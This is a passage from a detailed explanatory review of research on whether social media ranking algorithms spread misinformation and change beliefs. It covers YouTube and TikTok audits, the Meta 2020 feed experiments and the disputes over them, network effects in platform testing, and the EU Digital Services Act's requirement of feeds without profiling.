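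The two studies cover different periods and measure different things. Low-credibility posts could reach fewer people on average than mainstream posts because the accounts posting them have smaller audiences, and still reach more people than mainstream posts from accounts with audiences of the same size.

Comparing posts with similar engagement can also make some posts seem amplified when they weren't, because engagement depends on impressions. If 2% of viewers like a mainstream post and 1% like a low-credibility one, the mainstream post needs 5,000 impressions to collect 100 likes and the low-credibility post needs 10,000. Among posts with 100 likes, the low-credibility one will seem to have been boosted twofold, even if the ranking gave it no advantage. Corsi's result is therefore suggestive, but weaker evidence about ranking than a comparison of randomly assigned feeds. Huszár and colleagues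 had such feeds but used them to study political posts.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) also studies Twitter before it became X, and examines which accounts the ranking made visible. Its authors call their work a description of what users experienced and don't claim to have separated the algorithm's effect from users' preferences. This is sensible because nobody can now rerun the platform they studied.

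### Newer audits, mostly of TikTok

All the YouTube results above describe a system that has since changed. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say their conclusions apply to the period after YouTube revised its recommendations in 2019, and they note that nobody can rebuild the earlier version to test it. *Rabble-Rousers* reports that YouTube's programming interface no longer offers the functions that made many of these audits possible, which makes follow-up work harder.

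Much of the recent work audits TikTok, where results may become outdated even faster. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier findings reproduced poorly and were valid only for a short time. Chance differences between accounts also make audits harder to reproduce. On YouTube, Tomlein and colleagues found that bots with identical settings shared only about 70% of their recommendations, so they ran ten bots for each topic. Kapwing did not repeat its counts of AI slop on YouTube Shorts and TikTok in this way.

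The version of the platform matters too. Earlier TikTok audits mainly used the website, according to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026). The paper develops a way to audit the mobile app and examines whether the app's controls give users any real influence. Users have complained that the "Not Interested" button doesn't stop TikTok from showing them more of the same. The button could have an effect and still leave them dissatisfied. If it cut unwanted videos from 20 in 100 to 18, a large enough audit would detect the difference, but most users wouldn't notice it.

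Several audits track how a subject takes up more of the feed over time, including *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* and, for divisive subjects, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026). A feed can show more of a subject without showing more misleading content.

*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* labels falsehoods in videos about breast cancer, but it audits TikTok's search results, not its feed. The researchers use an AI model to classify screenshots of the videos and check its labels against human labels. This method could allow much larger audits of falsehood. Tomlein and colleagues needed five people to label 2,914 videos and had to leave the videos on YouTube's homepage out of their first analysis.

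Larger audits would still need to cover many subjects. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* cites systematic reviews in which 20% to 87% of the health posts studied contained misinformation, depending on subject and platform. Because the range is so wide, a result about breast cancer can't substitute for one about vaccines, let alone elections.

### Do slanted recommendations change opinions?

Audits with bots can't measure opinions, so Liu and colleagues built a website that resembled YouTube and recruited people to use it. They ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 participants in total. In three of the experiments, participants watched an opening video and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Some received a balanced set, with two videos from the same side as the last one and two from the other, while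 others received a slanted set, with three from the same side and one from the other. Participants answered questions about the issue roughly a week before the session and again immediately after. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. On an opinion scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04, and most comparisons showed no significant effect. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05, both in a conservative direction.

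The remaining experiment tested the rabbit hole. Liu and colleagues gave participants no choice of videos and showed them a fixed sequence about the minimum wage, which either stayed equally extreme or became more so. Escalation had no detectable effect. Moderates' opinions did depend on whether the sequence was liberal or conservative, which shows that the videos could persuade people and that the survey could detect it. The rabbit hole also seems to be rare in practice. When the team analysed transcripts of YouTube's actual recommendations, they found that extreme videos led on average to slightly more moderate ones.

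The experiments with free choice are a weaker test of recommendations than their size suggests. Each participant made at most four choices, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points amounts to between a quarter and a half of one video. Such a small change in viewing is unlikely to have a large effect on opinions about gun control. The study also has little bearing on false beliefs, because Liu and colleagues avoided subjects such as vaccine scepticism and white nationalism for ethical reasons, and opinions about policies such as the minimum wage are neither true nor false.

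In the published summary, Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has shifted to those who say that algorithms polarise people. This is reasonable for the claim that recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of users. But Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects on small groups of vulnerable people, or effects that take months or years. If 1% of participants had moved halfway across the scale (0.5), the average would have moved by 0.005, far too little for the experiments to detect.

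The size of a slow effect depends on how long each change in opinion lasts. Andrew Guess, a member of the team, told *Research Record* (Pavlak, 2025) that estimating slow effects might require "additional assumptions about the decay of persuasive effects". Suppose one session moves a viewer's opinion by 0.01, which the experiments would probably have missed, and the viewer has a session every day. If nothing fades, the opinion will have moved by 0.30 after a month. If half of the accumulated change fades before each new session, the total change will never exceed 0.02.

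## How much misleading content people see and whether it changes their beliefs

Liu and colleagues' participants watched slanted videos for 23 minutes on average. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month experiment on the platforms themselves, along with data on what all active American adults saw there. Academics did the research in partnership with Meta, which owns both platforms.

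Across 231 million Facebook accounts and 200 million Instagram accounts, untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw and 0.1% of what the median Instagram user saw. Meta's outside fact-checkers rated individual posts, and sources that repeatedly published misinformation collected strikes. A source counted as untrustworthy if it had at least two strikes.

### A low median and a long tail

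Exposure was very uneven, so these medians don't describe the most exposed users. About 53 million Facebook accounts, or 23%, received nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources. The average account in that group therefore saw about 13 times as much of it as the average account outside. For the most exposed 2.5%, about 5.8 million accounts, untrustworthy sources supplied at least 14% of everything they saw. In a commentary published by the University of Technology Sydney, the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu adds that these sources supplied roughly 60% of the political and social content these accounts saw from pages and groups.

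Two platforms with the same average share of misleading content can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose every feed on one platform is 2% misleading, while on another 95% of users see nothing misleading and the other 5% have feeds that are 40% misleading. Both average 2%. If every misleading post does the same small amount of harm, the two platforms do equal harm, but if beliefs change only under heavy exposure, the second is much worse, even though its median user sees nothing misleading.

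Facebook users in the study viewed about 250 posts a day. If 1.1% of those came from untrustworthy sources, a typical user would see nearly three such posts a day, or about 1,000 a year.

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, argue that public debate usually overstates exposure by quoting large totals without comparing them with everything people see. For example, Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but their posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in the news feed. Counts of shares can also mislead, because people share different things from what they read. In one study the paper cites, fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data.

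Their review found concentrated exposure on other platforms too:

| Material seen by Americans | Heaviest users | Their share of all exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy sources on Facebook, 2020 | 23% | nearly 80% |
| Untrustworthy sources on Instagram, 2020 | 11% | 80% |
| Extremist YouTube channels, 2020 | 6.3% | 79.8% |
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter, 2016 | 1% | 80% |
| Vaccine-sceptical content, 2016–2019 | under 1% | 85% |

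Budak and colleagues conclude that a "narrow fringe" sees most of this material. The last three rows fit that conclusion better than the first does, because nearly a quarter of Facebook's adult users is a large group, even if only a small part of that group saw a lot of the material.

### Demand and recommendation

According to AdNews, most exposure to misleading content in 2020 came from sources that users had chosen to follow, not from recommendations or reshared posts. Budak and colleagues likewise argue that audience demand matters more than algorithms. On YouTube, 41% of views of far-right videos came from links on other websites, and only 0.4% of recommendations led to extremist channels. When the far-right network Parler went offline in January 2021, its users' overall consumption of fringe content didn't noticeably fall, because they moved to similar sites.

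Magdalena Wojcieszak, a professor who co-wrote the Facebook and Instagram study, told the University of Warsaw that people who encounter such content already hold strong views, which may lead them to seek it out. This seems likely for many of the heaviest users, but the data on which sources people follow can't establish it, because Facebook may have recommended some of them. X's ranked feed similarly led people to new accounts in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that feedback loops make it hard to separate audience demand from the effects of algorithms.

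### Misleading posts that fact-checkers don't flag

The 1.1% figure includes only sources that Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged. Rizoiu notes that these partners published roughly 300 US fact-checks in January 2020. But software then matched their verdicts to many more posts, labelling about 180 million during the year.

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in *Science* in May 2024 that unflagged content about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of flagged misinformation. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) describes how the three researchers combined experiments on 18,725 people with Facebook's viewing data. Rizoiu cites the estimate to show how much fact-checkers can miss.

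The team first showed participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each headline changed their intention to get vaccinated. Headlines lowered intentions more when they more strongly implied that the vaccine was bad for people's health, as MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains. The researchers then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 links that had circulated on Facebook in early 2021. Finally, they weighted each prediction by the number of people who had viewed the link:

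impact = effect per view × number of views

Flagged links lowered vaccination intentions more per view than unflagged vaccine-sceptical links, but they received only 8.7 million views among about 233 million users. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* (2024) reports that false claims lowered vaccination intentions by about 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying that by 8.7 million views and dividing by 233 million users gives a reduction of 0.06 points per user, close to the published estimate of 0.05. The estimate for unflagged vaccine-sceptical links was 2.28 points, 46 times the published estimate for flagged links.

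The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article said that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline never open the story.

The ratio between the two estimates is probably more reliable than the estimates themselves. People may pay less attention to a headline in a feed than in a survey, and its effect may fade before they decide whether to get vaccinated. Either would shrink both estimates by a similar proportion and leave the ratio much the same. But the ratio would fall if a tenth alarming headline has less effect than the first, because people saw unflagged stories far more often than flagged ones. The survey also measured whether people intended to get vaccinated, not what they believed,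 and someone can become more hesitant after reading about a rare death without believing anything false.

Multiplying Facebook's 1.1% by 46 would also be wrong, because the 46-fold estimate covers links about one subject over three months and measures impact, not exposure. It compares flagged with unflagged links, whereas Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues counted everything from a source with two strikes. That broader rule probably includes more, since websites rated as low-credibility received 5.1% of views in the vaccine data, 17 times the share of flagged links. But neither approach would have included the Chicago Tribune story.

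### Removing untrustworthy sources for three months

In an experiment that ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of their nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure in those feeds fell by about 70%, but average daily views of such posts fell by about 54%. One likely reason is that people also saw these posts outside the feed, where the treatment didn't apply. AdNews reports averages of 2.6 views a day with the treatment and 5.6 without it on Facebook, and 10.6 and 22.9 on Instagram.

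The researchers chose ten outcomes for each platform in advance, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, political polarisation and trust in the media. They found no statistically significant effect on any of these outcomes, even among people who had seen the most untrustworthy content beforehand.

This is strong evidence that a company can reduce exposure to known offenders, and that doing so for a few months doesn't produce large changes in the average user's beliefs. The conclusion doesn't extend much further, for several reasons:

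- **Dose.** On Facebook, the treatment removed about three of the 250 posts a person saw each day. On Instagram, it removed about 12 of 1,050.
- **Baseline.** Meta introduced emergency measures against falsehoods around the election, so the control group's feeds were also cleaner than usual.
- **Participants.** People who volunteer for such a study may differ from those who don't. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair, but it doesn't make the groups typical.
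- **Coverage.** Misleading posts from sources without two strikes stayed in both groups' feeds.

Rizoiu also points out that 12 of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees and that the measurements relied on Meta's systems. The lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text, but the project's independent evaluator had earlier called the arrangement "independence by permission".

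Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues claim only that such changes are unlikely to have "immediate effects". They also say that the experiment offers limited guidance on what happens when a platform gives up fact-checking, as Meta has since done in the United States. The August 2026 newspaper editorial *U.S. democracy doesn’t require the truth police* nevertheless used the study to argue against moderation. The experiment tested whether additional filtering changed beliefs, but it could not test moderation itself because both groups used a moderated platform.

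### How small an effect could the experiment detect?

A result that isn't statistically significant rules out only effects large enough for the study to find. For a simple comparison of two groups, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately:

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and the answer is in standard deviations. If the volunteers divided evenly between Facebook and Instagram, there were about 4,000 people in each group on each platform. The table shows what that implies, with rough figures for heavily exposed users and for a false claim that 30% of people believe:

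| People compared on one platform | Number in each group | Smallest detectable effect | Change in belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4,000 | 0.06 standard deviations | 3 percentage points |
| Most exposed quarter | 1,000 | 0.13 standard deviations | 6 percentage points |
| Most exposed 2.5% | 100 | 0.40 standard deviations | 18 percentage points |

Adjusting for people's pre-experiment answers would make these figures smaller, and correcting for testing ten outcomes would make them larger. The figures in the top row are small enough to make the study informative. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's ranked feed moved political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, and an effect half that size would probably have shown up in this study.

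The result for heavily exposed people is less informative than it seems. If someone in the top 2.5% also viewed 250 posts a day, at least 35 came from untrustworthy sources. A 54% cut would remove about 19 of them, six times the average reduction. If effects are proportional to the reduction, the effect in this group should be about six times as large, but so is the smallest effect that could be detected. The group would be especially informative only if effects grew faster than exposure.

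The average reduction in exposure may have been too small to change belief in any one claim by three percentage points. Over 91 days, the average Facebook user in the treatment group saw about 270 fewer posts from untrustworthy sources. Suppose a tenth of those posts, or 27, each contained a different false claim. A user asked about one of those claims would have seen only one fewer post about it. If seeing that post would have raised belief by 1.5 points, the same size as the effect on vaccination intentions, the experiment would probably not have detected the difference. If the treatment had removed five posts about the same claim, and their effects had added up without fading, the difference would have been 7.5 points, which the experiment would almost certainly have detected.

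Small effects of this kind are plausible, because experiments that show people falsehoods directly have found them. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes a randomised trial in Britain and the United States. Seeing five social media posts with misinformation about the COVID vaccine slightly reduced the number of people who said they would "definitely" get it. Other experiments gave more mixed results, and the statement concludes that the average effect on intentions is small.

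### Time on social media and accuracy of beliefs

Another approach is to follow people over time and check whether their beliefs become less accurate when they use social media more. *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* (Garrett, 2019) did this during two campaigns. In 2012, using social media for political information slightly increased false beliefs about Barack Obama, mostly among strong partisans, but had no effect on beliefs about his Republican opponent. In 2016, using it this way had no overall effect on beliefs about campaign issues.

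Garrett and a larger team have since repeated the approach with records of what people did on their devices. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026), they surveyed 1,400 Americans up to five times around the 2020 election, and another 1,200 up to seven times during the pandemic. For each survey, they picked true and false stories that had recently attracted a lot of engagement on social media and asked participants to judge a central claim from each. Tracking software recorded how long 624 people in the first group and 1,010 in the second spent on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram.

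Li and colleagues scored participants on how well they told true claims from false ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The average was about 0.75. Tracked time had no significant relationship with this score on any of the four platforms, even among people who called a platform their most important source of news. People who reported using YouTube more scored slightly higher in both studies, by 0.011 and 0.008 per unit of use, and the pandemic study found a similar result for reported Twitter use. The researchers suspect these positive results come from people misreporting their use.

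The estimates for self-reported use are precise, with standard errors of 0.002 to 0.003. The study would therefore probably have detected a decline of 0.006 to 0.008 per unit of use, such as a drop from 0.75 to about 0.742. This makes it unlikely that social media use as a whole was seriously damaging most people's ability to judge widely shared stories.

But time on a platform is a very indirect measure of exposure to falsehoods. If about 1% of what people see comes from untrustworthy sources, an extra hour on Facebook consists almost entirely of other things, including accurate news that may improve their scores. A net effect of zero could therefore be a small harm offset by a small benefit. Experiments in which people quit Facebook give this some support. According to Li and colleagues, people who stopped using it in 2020 knew less about current events but were also modestly less likely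 to believe three false claims. In a 2018 experiment, quitting made people's political knowledge less accurate.

The panels are also too short to show slow changes within one person. If years on Facebook had gradually made someone worse at recognising falsehoods, most of the decline would have happened before the first survey. Comparing light and heavy users could reveal such a decline. Li and colleagues made that comparison and saw no clear pattern, but light and heavy users differ in many other ways, which could create a pattern or conceal one.

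### From three months to several years

Whether three months is long enough depends mainly on how quickly changes in belief fade. Suppose untrustworthy posts push a person's beliefs by the same small amount every day, and the accumulated change fades with a fixed half-life, the time it takes for half of it to disappear. When a platform removes some of those posts, the difference between the treated and untreated groups grows towards a long-run value:

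difference after time t = long-run difference × (1 − 2^(−t ÷ half-life))

This formula includes both the new exposure that the treated group avoids and the fading of beliefs it acquired earlier. With a smallest detectable effect of 0.06 standard deviations, it gives:

| Half-life | Share of the long-run difference present after three months | Smallest long-run difference the experiment could detect |
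|---|---|---|
| 1 week | almost 100% | 0.06 standard deviations |
| 1 month | 88% | 0.07 standard deviations |
| 1 year | 16% | 0.39 standard deviations |
| 5 years | 3% | 1.8 standard deviations |

If changes in belief fade within a month, the experiment is nearly as informative about years of exposure as a longer one would be. If they take a year to fade by half, the experiment could easily have missed a long-run effect of a third of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the median to about the 63rd percentile.

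Budak and colleagues cite research showing that effects on attitudes tend to fade quickly, which favours the upper rows. They infer that harm is less likely to build up in typical users than in the few who often see misleading content. However, paying people to unfollow partisan influencers reduced their hostility towards the other party for at least six months. That doesn't necessarily mean the change faded slowly, because people who left those accounts unfollowed would have kept avoiding their posts.

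Running the experiment for several years would settle some of this, but participants' friends would still see the removed posts and could repeat the claims in conversation. A longer experiment would still not measure the effect on supply that Clementson describes.

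## What happens when engagement ranking or resharing is switched off

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues cut feed exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% and left the rest of the ranking alone. In the same three months of 2020, other academics working with Meta changed feeds more broadly. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led two experiments, one that put posts in chronological order and one that removed reshared posts. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reported a third, which demoted posts from sources that shared the user's politics. All three changed how much people saw from sources that repeatedly post misinformation:

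| Change to the feed | Share in ordinary feed | Share in changed feed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order, Facebook | 2.6% | 4.4% | +69% |
| Chronological order, Instagram | 1.3% | 1.6% | +22% |
| No reshares, Facebook | 2.6% | 1.8% | −31% |
| Fewer like-minded sources, Facebook | 0.76% | 0.55% | −28% |

The figures for chronological order and reshares come from the University of Texas at Austin's announcement of the results, *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Nyhan and colleagues measured misinformation sources differently, so their percentages aren't comparable with the others. The 2.6% figure is well above the 1.1% that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues reported for the median Facebook user. The 2.6% is an average, which the most exposed people raise, and the volunteers used Facebook more than most people do.

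### Chronological order

Facebook's ranked feed showed people a smaller share of content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed did, with an amplification of 0.59. Besides favouring posts people were likely to click on, Facebook demoted posts that fact-checkers had rated false and sources that repeatedly posted them. A purely chronological feed cannot apply such penalties, and it favours accounts that post often.

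The experiment therefore compared chronological order with a combination of engagement predictions and demotion, and it can't separate the effects of those two. Untrustworthy content made up 2.6% of the ranked feed and 4.4% of the chronological one. If engagement predictions alone would have produced 6%, they made the feed worse than chronological order, and demotion more than made up for it. If they would have produced 3%, they improved on chronological order even without demotion. The experiment would have recorded the same results in both cases.

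In contrast, uncivil posts fell from 3.2% of the Facebook feed to about 1.8% with chronological order, even though political content rose from 13.5% to about 15.6%. On Instagram, neither the rise in untrustworthy content nor the change in incivility was statistically significant, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

Participants with chronological feeds also spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than those with ranked feeds (37% more than the average monthly user, compared with 73% more). If both groups saw posts at the same rate per minute, the number of untrustworthy posts seen rose by about a third, not two-thirds (1.69 × 1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 1.34). Iyer reports that people with chronological feeds moved some of their time to other apps, adding 2.19 hours on TikTok and 5.63 hours on YouTube over the study. The exposure figures don't include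 what they saw there, so their total exposure could have risen by more or less than a third.

Despite these changes, the chronological feed had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

### Removing reshares

More than a quarter of the posts in Facebook users' feeds are reshares, according to *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023). Removing them cut the share of untrustworthy content by 30.6%, which implies that reshared posts came from untrustworthy sources much more often than other posts did. If reshares made up exactly a quarter of the feed, and the posts that replaced them were like the ones that remained, then about 5% of reshares came from untrustworthy sources, compared with 1.8% of other posts:

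(0.25 × 5.0%) + (0.75 × 1.8%) = 2.6%

But removing reshares also cut the political news people saw by more than half, a larger proportional drop than for untrustworthy content. Friends' share of the feed fell by 10 percentage points, while groups gained 8 and pages gained 2.

Participants whose feeds had no reshares knew less about the news. Cunningham (2023), in *Meta 2020 elections experiments*, puts the drop at 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. The effect is clear among the volunteers but less certain for Facebook users in general. Although participants saw less content from unreliable sources, they didn't become measurably better or worse at judging factual claims. Their loss of knowledge doesn't mean they came to believe anything false, since someone who never hears about an event can't answer questions about it.

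### Reducing like-minded sources

Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything, political or not, from friends, groups and pages that Facebook's software classed as sharing the user's politics. They made the demotion as strong as they could without nearly emptying some people's feeds. Among their 23,377 participants, like-minded sources made up 36.2% of the feed in the treatment group, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The average participant in the control group viewed 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while the average participant in the treatment group viewed 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources.

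Posts from the other political side filled only part of the gap, rising from 20.7% to 27.9% of the feed. Posts from sources that leaned neither way rose more, from 25.6% to 35.9%. People also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, so their engagement with these posts fell less than their exposure to them.

Demoting like-minded sources didn't target accuracy, yet it removed 0.62 posts a day by sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. For the average participant, the like-minded sources must therefore have included more of these repeat misinformation posters than the sources that replaced them.

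None of the study's eight main measures of attitudes changed significantly, including hostility towards the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and none of their 272 subgroup tests found a significant effect. However, the experiment was a weak test of whether misinformation changes beliefs, because it cut participants' exposure to repeat sharers of misinformation by less than one post a day. Nyhan and colleagues tested only the removal of like-minded content, for ethical reasons, and caution that adding it might polarise people more than removing it depolarises them.

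### The dispute over the baseline

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (September 2024) that the chronological-feed experiment had an unusual control group. During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed to limit false claims about voter fraud. The ranking that Guess and colleagues used for comparison therefore changed partway through, and their paper didn't report this.

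Only 12 of the 63 measures are publicly known. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes them using a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee investigating the attack on the US Capitol. Some measures reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the probability, as estimated by software, that it contained hate speech or incitement, so a post with an estimated probability of 80% lost 80% of its distribution. Others demoted publishers with low scores for news quality, posts with keywords about voter fraud, and users who repeatedly posted claims that fact-checkers had rated false. Facebook ended several of these measures in late November and December 2020, then temporarily restored them after the attack on 6 January.

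Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of the temporary measures using a separate Meta dataset on views of links to more than a thousand news sources. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of these views that went to untrustworthy sources was around 24% lower than in the rest of the surrounding year. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the temporary measures may account for a considerable part of that difference.

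A rough correction suggests that the measures explain some but not all of the difference. The table is based on the assumptions that the 24% reduction applies to everything the experiment counted and that the measures changed only the ranked feed. If the measures began on 3 November, they were in place for 51 of the experiment's 91 days.

| Assumption about the emergency measures | Ranked feed without them | Chronological feed | Reduction due to ordinary ranking |
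|---|---|---|---|
| They had no effect | 2.6% | 4.4% | 41% |
| They applied from 3 November | 3.0% | 4.4% | 32% |
| They applied throughout | 3.4% | 4.4% | 22% |

The 24% figure is uncertain because it comes from comparing two periods. Heavy mainstream coverage of the election could have lowered the share of untrustworthy content without any change in ranking, and a surge in false claims could have hidden part of the measures' effect. The measures may also have reduced untrustworthy content in the chronological feed by limiting what people's friends saw and reshared. If so, both feeds would have contained more of it without the measures, and the reduction due to ordinary ranking would be larger than the table suggests.

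Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook was using at the time. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they agreed that readers shouldn't apply the result to other periods, but said their overall conclusions stood. They had also warned in their original paper that a different ranking system might give different results. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, said Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them widely.

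The reply is right about the experiment itself. Because users were randomly assigned to feeds, the comparison holds for late 2020, when people with chronological feeds saw a larger share of untrustworthy content than they would have seen in Facebook's normal feed. The finding that the change had no measurable effect on attitudes also holds for that period. But the experiment doesn't support a general claim that Facebook's ranking protects people from misinformation, since Facebook could and did remove some of the protection a few months later.

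### When everyone's feed changes

All three experiments changed the feeds of people scattered across Facebook, whose friends mostly kept the ordinary ranking. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that such experiments can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. A person with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through ranked feeds and then reshared. According to Iyer, Guess and colleagues acknowledged this too.

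Changing everyone's feed can have a much larger effect than changing the feeds of scattered individuals, because stories spread in chains. Suppose a false story has to pass through five people's feeds, and a new ranking cuts the chance that each person sees it and passes it on by 20%. If only the last person's feed changes, the chance that the story completes the chain falls by 20%. If all five feeds change, it falls by 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). An experiment on scattered individuals would measure only the 20% drop.

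In *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested changes designed to increase video sharing on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. They ran two experiments on the same changes at once. The treatment group shared 7.8% more than the control group when the researchers assigned each user separately, and 26.6% more when they assigned whole clusters of people who interacted with each other. People who receive a video often send one back, so with individual assignment the treatment also increased sharing in the control group, which made the difference look smaller.

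Even 26.6% may understate the platform-wide effect, because the experiments covered 2% of users and more than half of all shares on Kuaishou went from one cluster to another. The study measured sharing of all videos, so it can't show how much Meta's experiments missed about misleading content.

Creators are even harder to study. If a page has 100,000 followers and researchers change the feeds of 1% of users, only about 1,000 of its followers will see a different feed. The page's owner gets almost the same response as before and has little reason to post differently. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes this problem in Facebook's tests of a change to the reactions viewers could send to Stories. Tests that assigned viewers individually detected no effect on creators, because creators heard from viewers in both groups. A test that assigned clusters of users found differences among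 creators.

LinkedIn has used clusters to measure effects on creators since 2019, but *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) notes that the creators in such tests tend to be unrepresentative, so researchers have to adjust the results.

Changing the feed for everyone could therefore have a larger or smaller effect than Meta's experiments found, or even the opposite effect. If nobody on Facebook could reshare, false stories would lose an important way of spreading beyond a publisher's followers, and pages that depend on viral posts might stop making them. But people might copy and paste the stories instead. If everyone had a chronological feed, publishers of every kind would gain more from posting constantly, which could fill feeds with low-quality material.

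The experiments found effects of less than 0.03 standard deviations on hostility between US political parties. Cunningham guesses that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, because they briefly change one person's feed without changing their friends' feeds. An effect of 0.03 would then correspond to a total of 0.3 to 0.6, compared with growth in hostility of about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. Cunningham doubts that social media is the main cause of this growth, because hostility had been growing for 20 years before social media existed and hasn't risen consistently in other countries.

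Bak-Coleman and colleagues go further and say that individual-level experiments have limited value unless they address these problems. This is fair if the question is how ranking affects a whole society. But individual-level experiments do measure what happens when one person switches feeds and everyone else keeps theirs, which is what someone choosing between two feeds needs to know.

### The right to a feed without profiling

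Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. A platform can keep its profiled feed as the default. The alternative can be chronological, but a list of the platform's most popular posts would also qualify. The article sets no standard of accuracy for the content shown.

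Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but users had trouble finding them, and the apps kept switching back to the profiled version. Bits of Freedom, a digital-rights group, sued Meta. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court enforced users' right to a feed without profiling, ordering Meta to make the option easy to reach and to remember a user's choice. Meta said it would appeal.

The European Commission's main actions against social media companies have relied on other parts of the Act. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and failure to give researchers access to public data, according to Matheson's *EU Commission finds platform's addictive design breaches DSA*. PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine* reports a €200 million fine against Temu, a shopping platform, in May 2026.

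The European Commission has begun to look at personalised ranking in two cases about addictive design, not misleading content. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists "highly personalised recommender systems", infinite scroll and autoplay among the features that may harm users' physical and mental wellbeing. Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* notes a similar preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026. If the Commission confirms these findings, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

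Article 38 probably won't reduce exposure to misleading content much, and could even increase it. On Facebook in 2020, people who switched to chronological order saw a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources. The effect on the platform as a whole would be small if few people switched. If 5% of users did, and their share rose from 2.6% to 4.4%, the average across all users would rise only to about 2.7%.

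A platform could avoid even this increase by demoting unreliable publishers in its non-profiling feed, because a publisher's record of posting falsehoods contains no information about the reader's interests. Article 38 allows this but doesn't require it. It also doesn't require a feed without reshares, although removing reshares lowered exposure to untrustworthy sources in 2020 and switching to chronological order didn't.

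The effect on any one person depends heavily on whom they follow. Suppose someone follows only careful sources, but half of their ranked feed comes from other accounts, and 4% of those accounts' posts are misleading. Switching to a feed of followed accounts would cut the misleading share from 2% to almost nothing. But someone who follows dozens of conspiracy pages would see everything those pages post, including any posts that the ranking had been demoting. Gauthier and colleagues' results on X suggest that long-standing users would also keep the accounts they had found through earlier recommendations.

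## What demotion and alternative rankings achieve

A platform can keep its ranked feed but demote particular posts, which stay online with lower scores. It can also change the criteria it uses to rank posts, as in bridging-based ranking.

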